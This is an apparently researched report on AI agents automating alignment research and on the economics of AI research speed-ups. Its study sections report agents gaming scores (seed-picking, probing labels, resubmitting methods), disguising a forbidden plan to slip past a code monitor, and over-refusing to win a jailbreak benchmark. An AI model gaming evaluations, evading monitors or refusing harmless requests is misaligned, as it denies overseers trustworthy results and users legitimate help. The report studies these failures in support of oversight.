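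### Does the result carry over?

The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions without limit, which let them keep whatever happened to score well. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On math problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries that used them.

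A better test is whether the methods work on data the agents did not use to develop them. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made results on code worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so better ones remain untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up the trial poorly. But the agents also tended to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they were given, and methods that do this may not work in a larger system without those quirks.

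### Hours, dollars and results

The people in Anthropic's second study earned $150 an hour. At that rate, two researchers working eight-hour days for seven days would have cost $16,800. The agents cost about the same, $18,000, but achieved more.

The agents worked a total of 160 hours a day, as many as 20 people working eight-hour days. One human hour costs as much as almost seven agent-hours.

Counting by results requires a guess about how long people would have taken to get from 0.23 to 0.97. At their first week's pace, they would have needed another 45 person-days, costing $54,000. The nine agents took five days, or 45 agent-days, so each agent would count as one researcher.

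That guess could be far off in either direction. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, which might have stalled near 0.23 however long they worked. They might have got much further if they had spent the time inventing new methods, as the agents did, but nobody gave people the same task with the same freedom.

The comparison of $16,800 with $18,000 also leaves out several costs. The researchers' figure excludes the compute they used to train models. The agents started from the researchers' code, so reaching 0.97 took both sums, or $34,800. Neither figure covers choosing the problem, building test sets that are hard to game, developing the agents' setup, or catching the cheating. Anthropic's own researchers may cost well over $150 an hour, which would make the agents comparatively cheaper.

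### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported on agents that tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each one for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

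The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior a method closed. It was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

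The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed for each failure. The last column shows how long the agents took to beat the best idea from a human researcher. The figures come from the first version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
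| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | No human ideas |
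| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The best methods also improved behavior on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

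The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had published on at least one of the failures, and they had up to eight hours to work out a training method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people chose to work on, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero after the capability check. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

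This was a much harder test for the people than for the agents. The people submitted their ideas through a form and could not revise them after seeing the results. METR's expenditure horizon, by contrast, compares agents with people who could run experiments. Overlooking one benchmark was enough to reduce a good idea's score to zero. The agents got scores for roughly 150 methods per failure. If the five agents used their full 48 hours, each method took about 1.6 agent-hours, so they would have made around 20 attempts in 6.4 hours. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

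They also tested whether human ideas could help the agents by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Human suggestions had helped a lot in the first study, but those suggestions were vague and mainly kept the agents from pursuing the same ideas. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for fixing jailbreaks, the search was broader at first, but the agents had converged again within about 20 methods.

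### What the $4 leaves out

An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour in inference. Five agents working 6.4 hours each cost $128, while a researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200. The table compares the two studies.

| | Weak-to-strong study | August study, per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 112 | Up to 8 per idea |
| Agent-hours | 800 | 32 |
| Human labor at $150 an hour | $16,800 | Up to $1,200 per idea |
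| Cost of agents | $18,000, including experiments | $128, inference only |
| Result | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for people | Agents pass the best human idea |

The gap between $4 and $22 an hour comes at least partly from the cost of experiments, which only the higher figure includes. In a larger version of the August experiment, 12 agents, each with eight H100s, worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, each agent-hour cost $4 for inference and $16 for chips. Experiments would then make up 80% of the total, within the 70% to 90% range that METR found for most of its runs. Even at $22 an hour, the 32 agent-hours in the table would cost only $704.

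The later hours of a run may have done little to improve the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues audited some of the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. Petri scores the behavior from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7, so the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one. The audit covered only four methods for each of the two failures, but it suggests that agents can keep raising a benchmark score after the behavior has stopped improving.

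The fixes also lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check missed these losses because its samples were too small to catch a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. When Anthropic announced the results in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), it said the fixes did not degrade capabilities. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve them.

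In the most encouraging result, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent's best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to perfect behavior on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. However, the agent was optimizing for this audit, which covers only those ten failures. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the agent matched Anthropic's alignment training as a whole.

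### Who writes the tests?

At $22 an hour, 1% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 would keep about 2,600 agents running around the clock, or nearly 290 teams the size of the one in the weak-to-strong study. If each team finished a problem in five days, as that one nearly did, they would need about 21,000 new problems a year that can be scored reliably and automatically, far more than alignment researchers have.

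Wen and colleagues argue that the key bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without gaming them. The August study by Chen and colleagues shows why this is difficult. When agents were scored on a single test of prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed 2% on a second test that the agents hadn't seen and did worse than the untrained model on a third, though it did well on a fourth. Agents scored on a single jailbreak test often found they could win easily by refusing nearly everything. One such model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

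Using several tests helps, but someone has to check that they measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark they considered. With four to six benchmarks for each of the ten failures, that is 2,000–3,000 items, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. If each item took two minutes, the inspection would have cost $10,000–$15,000 at $150 an hour, more than the inference for all ten failures, which cost at most $9,600. Later agents can reuse the benchmarks, which spreads the expense, but researchers have to replace them as models improve and the questions become too easy.

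Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so agents working on them have no score to improve.

### Work that no number can score

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith divides research by how people judge its quality. In "number go up" work, they can use a measurement, as PGR was used for the nine agents. Most empirical science needs more judgment, because experts have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Much alignment research is this kind of empirical work, including most research on the internal computations of models. In conceptual research, people think and argue about a question, but no later result shows who was right.

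Conceptual alignment research includes working out how a future system might evade oversight, or whether a plan for controlling it makes sense. Carlsmith worries most about automating this kind of work, because people have a poor record of judging it. Philosophers and forecasters disagree for decades, while physicists mostly don't. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer who wants to train an AI to match the best human work would first have to decide whose work is best.

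Even so, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic. He thinks laboratories could automate empirical alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest of alignment research. Thousands of automated researchers could test, for instance, whether a debate between two AI systems helps people recognize the better argument. He thinks this could be enough to build an AI that does all alignment research safely at the level of top human experts. People who think alignment first needs a deep theoretical advance would disagree, because empirical work may never show whether a proposed theory is right.

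*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) adds a category for direct work on making a particular system more aligned. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was of this kind. Direct work may become cheap before either kind of research does, but a lab would still need research to know what to aim for and whether it had succeeded.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that even automated researchers that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous system is safe. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. An AI's mistakes may also be unlike a person's. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

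Combining the evidence is another problem. Suppose a laboratory runs ten tests, each of which would catch a deceptive model 90% of the time. If the tests are independent, such a model has a one in ten billion chance of passing them all. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption, the model's chance of passing is at least 5%. Assuming independence would then understate that chance by a factor of hundreds of millions, even if every test result were correct. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

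### The price of checking

Each minute of a $150-an-hour researcher's time costs $2.50, so

cost of a checked agent-hour = cost of the agent + $2.50 × minutes of human checking

Agents cost $22 an hour, so nine minutes of human checking per agent-hour doubles the cost. With 51 minutes of checking, an agent-hour costs as much as an hour of human work.

A reliable score shortens checking because people only have to read the top-scoring papers. If reading and judging one of the short papers from the August study takes half an hour, checking the top-scoring one costs $75. Without a score, someone would have to read all 150 papers for each failure, which would take 75 hours and cost $11,250. The inference that produced those papers cost at most $960. For research that depends on judgment, human review could therefore cost more than ten times as much as the AI labor, and cheaper tokens would hardly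 change the total.

So far, checking the agents' research seems to take people much less time than doing it themselves. Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if agents pursue scores alone and the agents' ideas become harder to follow.

Agents may also need supervision while they work. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week neural network design project in which a person spent one to two hours a day watching for problems during active phases. At $150 an hour, that supervision costs $150 to $300 a day, or $6 to $13 per agent-hour if the agent runs around the clock. This is more than the $4 an hour for inference in the August study. The paper does not claim that the agent was cheaper than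 a human researcher.

AI can do some of the checking. Chen and colleagues used an automated scan to flag suspicious records among all 1,601 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4% of the total), and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the winning methods involved cheating. But the count includes only the cheating that these checks caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

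### Will capabilities research speed up first?

If work that can be scored reliably is the easiest to automate, capabilities research may benefit before alignment research does. One forecaster predicts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The forecaster rated five areas of each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers meaning that AI labor should help sooner. The ratings combine the forecaster's own judgments with those of three chatbots.

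| Factor (weight) | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback (2.5) | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor rather than compute (2.5) | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine work rather than new insight (1.5) | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks (1.0) | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate (0.5) | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI (0.4) | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data (0.2) | 3.3 | 6.8 |
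| Weighted average | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The two most heavily weighted factors, feedback and compute, nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers get much better feedback, but their work needs more compute, so extra labor helps them less. The other factors put capabilities ahead, and the weight on compute would have to more than double to close the gap. The scores of individual areas overlap, however. Research on training large models from scratch scores 5.4, below tests for dangerous capabilities (5.9) and work on controlling untrustworthy AI (5.8). Theoretical alignment research scores lowest, at 4.0.

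The forecaster spent about a week on the model and calls it highly uncertain. One commenter replied that AI systems may well not sabotage safety research, so the two fields could speed up at about the same time. The forecaster answered that removing this factor doesn't change the outcome, and the figures in the table support this. Another reply pointed out that mediocre work is more useful in some fields than in others. For example, researchers can use a large collection of clumsy attacks to test a safety monitor, but they would gain little from as many mediocre ideas for training a model.

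The first commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that capabilities researchers may have to let a new model work for a week to tell whether it is better at week-long tasks. Their feedback will therefore slow down as models improve, while many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. But Chen and colleagues, whose agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train, warn that harder alignment failures may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days. In that case, alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

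Both could be right about different kinds of failure. A model gives in to a user's mistaken belief within one conversation, so an agent can test a fix dozens of times a day. If a model behaves well until it gains access to something valuable, each test might take days of observation. The August study included only failures of the first kind.

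## Why does progress grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers?

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company runs AI researchers nominally equivalent to 24 million people in the first quarter of 2027. If it employs 4,000 human researchers, its research labor has grown about 6,000-fold, but its progress multiplier is only 4.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, another part of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain that a multiplier of 4 means the company achieves in one week what would take four weeks without any AI built after 2024. The multiplier covers only software (algorithms and data) and holds compute fixed. *Takeoff Forecast* attributes about half of AI progress to growth in training compute, so if software improved four times as fast, AI as a whole would improve about 2.5 times as fast.

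| Quarter of 2027 | Nominal researcher-equivalents | Best AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 million | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| Second | 40 million | Superhuman coder | 10 |
| Third | 63 million | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 |
| Fourth | 90 million | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

The workforce less than quadruples over the year while the multiplier grows 500-fold, so almost all of the multiplier's growth comes from better AI researchers rather than more of them.

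The multiplier starts low partly because a superhuman coder does only part of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding goes about 100 times as fast, while people still choose the experiments and wait for the results. They guess that a laboratory with almost unlimited code could put all its compute behind one urgent project at a time (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2), and test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). Blind spots shared by identical copies could slow it by up to a fifth. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply these guesses to get 5.8 and settle on 5.

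Progress would still grow more slowly than labor if AI automated the whole research job. A hypothetical superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at everything, works 30 times as fast, and has 30 copies for every human researcher at its company. That is 900 times as much labor, but the estimated multiplier on progress is 25, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and all need compute for their experiments.

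### Crowding

Economists often describe crowding with a simple formula:

progress ∝ L^λ

L is the amount of research labor, and λ, the parallelization exponent, is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.3, doubling the rate takes ten times as many researchers.

| Increase in labor | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
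| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 32 | 126 |

The exponent relating progress to the number of researchers probably falls as a laboratory grows. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With those values, a laboratory that grows from 800 to 200,000 employees has 250 times as many people but gets only about ten times as much done.

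Adding researchers increases progress less than speeding them up by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making every researcher 30 times as fast would multiply progress by 7, and that having 30 times as many researchers would then multiply it by only a further 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. Thirty researchers who start together have to plan their experiments without each other's results, whereas a single fast researcher can read each result before planning the next experiment.

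AI researchers may also all have the same idea. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, agents without assigned starting directions soon settled on similar approaches, and METR's apple-picking model describes this duplicated effort. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this makes research different from manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make twice as many robots, but a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing.

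Trammell, who heads Epoch AI's economics work, thinks that even L^λ is too generous for very large workforces. Under that formula, a laboratory with enough researchers could make progress at any speed it liked. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling:

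effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology is whatever allows people or AIs to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell's example is Anthropic's system for running agents in teams. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the ceiling never limits progress. If it improves more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later than standard models predict. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation might raise the growth rate once rather than indefinitely.

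AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. However, being so similar could also slow their progress. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that lack of diversity would multiply the progress of their superhuman researchers by about 0.25 to 0.95, a range that alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of almost four. Trammell thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

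Hardly anyone has measured this for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and the same amount of time. This would separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find as a field advances, which slows progress even for a lone researcher.

### Experiment compute

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to test their ideas, and more researchers don't bring more chips. Economists model this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

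F = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is the rate of progress, L is labor, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labor. ρ sets how well one input can replace the other, and economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a lack of compute, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^a × K^(1−a), which Kwa used to combine code with other work.

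Suppose labor L and compute K both equal 1 today, so F is also 1, and labor then grows while compute stays the same. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, so F can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a at 0.5, this ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
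| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The first tenfold increase in labor has a similar effect in most rows, so we can't learn much about the ceiling from early measurements of AI speed-ups. The ceiling also depends on a. When ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 20 if a is 0.7 but only 2.4 if a is 0.3.

Crowding lowers these figures further. If λ is 0.5, 1,000 times as many researchers do only as much work as about 32 times as many would without crowding, and at ρ = −0.2 they make progress only 4.2 times as fast.

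Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how low the ceiling probably is. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. For example, Oberfield and Raval estimate that σ is 0.7 in American manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about sixfold.

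Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The manufacturing data cover about twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, not thousandfold ones. They describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also mostly cover short periods, and over longer ones firms reorganize around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

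Another argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This might not help if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, since those grow along with the models. But over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of these large experiments that anyone could run fell. Forethought argues that they aren't the real constraint, because algorithmic progress didn't slow as their number fell.

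Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This estimate depends heavily on a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic would dispute this judgment.

### Two estimates from laboratory data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on wages, headcounts, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages is treating compute and employees as substitutes, while a company whose ratio hardly changes needs them in fixed proportions.

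With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that labor can easily replace compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the input was instead the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

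The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages toward compute. Spending a larger share on raw compute as it got cheaper suggests that they could use it in place of researchers. But when the same spending is measured in experiments, the companies were spending a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with more researchers.

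We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so only changes in headcount can show how companies responded to prices. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses somewhat better data but ignores the growth of models. Adding training compute to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correctly specified.

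Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are both in that group.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much slower a laboratory would go with less labor, rather than how much faster it would go with more. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, about 10 million H100s running for a year.

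| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Skill | Nobody above the median | Ordinary mix | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects a much smaller speed-up has to explain why adding labor would affect progress so much less than removing it.

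The CES formula provides one possible explanation. Allowing for crowding but leaving out skill, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much effective labor as NormalCorp, and SlowCorp has about 1/160 as much. With ρ at −0.4, AutomatedCorp would be only about four times faster than NormalCorp, while SlowCorp would be almost 40 times slower. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing 99% of the water destroys most of the crop but having 100 times as much water adds little.

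This asymmetry appears only if today's laboratories have fairly balanced labor and compute, and Greenblatt doubts that they do. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so there can't be one narrow range in which both inputs are useful. Companies also can't buy much faster or better employees at any price, so they haven't raised human ability to the point where more would stop helping. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have only median researchers. To them, a human laboratory would look like AutomatedCorp, and they could use the same wheat argument to conclude that human speed and ability wouldn't help.

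One commenter objected that laboratories had years to adapt as their compute grew, while nobody has developed methods for doing research with what SlowCorp would have, the equivalent of 625,000 H100s per employee for a week. If AI research had always been short of labor, people would have automated more of it and designed training runs to finish within a day. SlowCorp would then do much better, so the argument would support a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. The commenter couldn't say how much smaller because such a world was too hard to picture.

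Greenblatt and Lifland concede that people lose more when their time is cut from a year to a week than they would gain if it were extended from one year to 50, because starting a project and switching between tasks take time. A few brilliant researchers may also matter more than a high average, in which case making everyone world-class would add less than the comparison suggests. The thought experiment makes a ceiling as low as a twofold speed-up hard to believe, but it is much weaker evidence for a 20-fold speed-up over a fivefold one.

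### How forecasting models treat the two limits

Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff dealt mainly with a different cause of slowing progress, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe its central parameter, r, as the number of times the value of AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They report that Davidson's best guess for r at full automation is 2. In its review of the model, Astral Codex Ten named bottlenecks as one of the most interesting open questions.

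Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Their report sets ρ to 0, so labor has no ceiling, an assumption that Forethought later called probably a bit too high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses a Cobb-Douglas function, but adds a crowding exponent:

growth in technology ∝ (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^λ × A^(−β)

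C is cognitive labor, P is the other inputs to research, and A^(−β) represents ideas getting harder to find as technology (A) advances. The 0.7 comes from labor's share of spending on all kinds of research in the United States, but AI laboratories spend a far larger share on compute. With the 0.7 and a λ of 0.5, multiplying cognitive labor by 1,000 would make technology advance 11 times as fast.

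Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead of a single formula. They asked researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of the compute, and adjusted the answer to 40% of normal speed for leading laboratories. A researcher who works 30 times as fast on the same chips has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this researcher would progress at 22% of the normal rate per hour of thought, which at 30 times the speed gives the sevenfold gain. They also multiplied separate guesses for every way AI could help, but rejected the resulting multiplier of 417 as too high.

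The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from their team at the AI Futures Project, predicts that full automation of coding will arrive about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it estimates smaller speed-ups along the way. The model includes penalties for crowding and, according to Kwa, combines labor and compute in roughly Cobb-Douglas form.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI research productivity rises for each point models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than choosing a function. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, so they don't rule out reaching 15% soon.

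### How much compute should run the researchers?

AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips, so a laboratory has to decide how to divide them. Suppose it has a fixed research budget and spends a share s on inference and the rest on experiments. With Cobb-Douglas returns,

progress ∝ s^a × (1 − s)^(1−a)

Slightly raising the inference share, s, increases progress through labor at a proportional rate of a/s and reduces it through experiments at a rate of (1 − a)/(1 − s). These rates are equal at the best split, where s = a, so the inference share should equal labor's exponent whatever the size of the budget. Crowding reduces the best share. If a and λ are both 0.5, labor's exponent falls to 0.25 while that of experiments stays at 0.5, so a third of the budget should go to inference.

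In AI 2027, the leading company spends 6% of its compute on running AI researchers and 35% on experiments at the end of 2027. If that split is optimal, labor's exponent is 6/41, or about 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the first quarter of that year, when 14% of compute went to experiments.

Surveys point to a wide range of values. The table converts researchers' guesses about the effect of compute into exponents, and assumes that the exponents for labor and compute add up to 1. The last estimate comes from a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

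| Who made the estimate | Change in compute | Speed of progress | Compute's exponent | Labor's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI safety researchers (median) | 10 times more | 1.18 times | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| The same six | 10 times less | 0.6 times | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for leading laboratories | 10 times less | 0.4 times | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gemini researcher | 10 times more | 5 times | 0.70 | 0.30 |

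Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the safety researchers' work needs less compute than the work of leading laboratories. If alignment research in general needs less compute, the best share for it to spend on inference would be higher too.

The third row seems to conflict with AI 2027's split, since an exponent of 0.60 would put 60% of the research budget into inference. Crowding explains part of the difference. The rest could come from how much labor the company has by then. Under the CES formula with a negative ρ, labor's exponent falls as labor becomes plentiful. With a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, a 1,000-fold increase in labor lowers the exponent from 0.5 to 0.20, which is within the range that AI 2027's splits imply.

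Inference made up 10% to 30% of the cost of most runs in METR's NanoGPT test, close to AI 2027's 15% to 30%, but the agents didn't choose this split to maximize progress.

Cheaper AI labor could raise or lower the best share of a research budget to spend on inference. Suppose a laboratory does best with half its budget on inference, and then AI researchers become ten times cheaper to run. With Cobb-Douglas returns (σ = 1), it should keep the same split and get ten times the labor. If σ is 0.71, it should cut inference to 34% and spend the savings on experiments. Under Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, inference should rise to 97% if σ is 2.58 and fall to 9% if σ is zero.

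Spending data from companies would help, because if a laboratory divides its money well, its spending shows how much it thinks each input adds. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. Theorists have also left the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI labor replacing human labor, but leaves the division of research compute among its uses to future work.

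### Could the right number of copies be zero?

Inference Magazine argues that a laboratory might do best to run no AI researchers. It guesses that about 60% of a laboratory's compute serves customers, 30% trains the next model and 10% runs experiments. Since a shortage of compute for experiments already limits progress, using some of that compute to run more researchers would slow research. On this view, an AI researcher is worth running only if its ideas are better than the best human's. The article also questions the common assumption that a company will run millions of copies on its training cluster, because the company would then have nowhere to train the next model.

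Human researchers strengthen this argument. The rule s = a assumes that all the labor is AI labor, but a laboratory with thousands of people already has some labor before it spends any compute on inference. Suppose it has H human researchers, and its whole research budget could pay for M researcher-equivalents. With Cobb-Douglas returns and AI that can do the whole job, the best amount of AI labor is

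aM − (1 − a)H

or none if this is negative. The table applies the formula to a laboratory with 4,000 human researchers. It takes half of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget as the research budget and 0.3 as labor's exponent, as the Gemini researcher's estimate implies. The costs are those in Greenblatt's calculation of how scarce the first expert-level AI might be.

| Cost of AI relative to a human expert | Researcher-equivalents the whole budget could buy | Best number to run | Share of research budget |
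|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3,800 | 0 | 0% |
| Equal | 38,000 | 8,600 | 23% |
| One-tenth | 380,000 | 111,000 | 29% |

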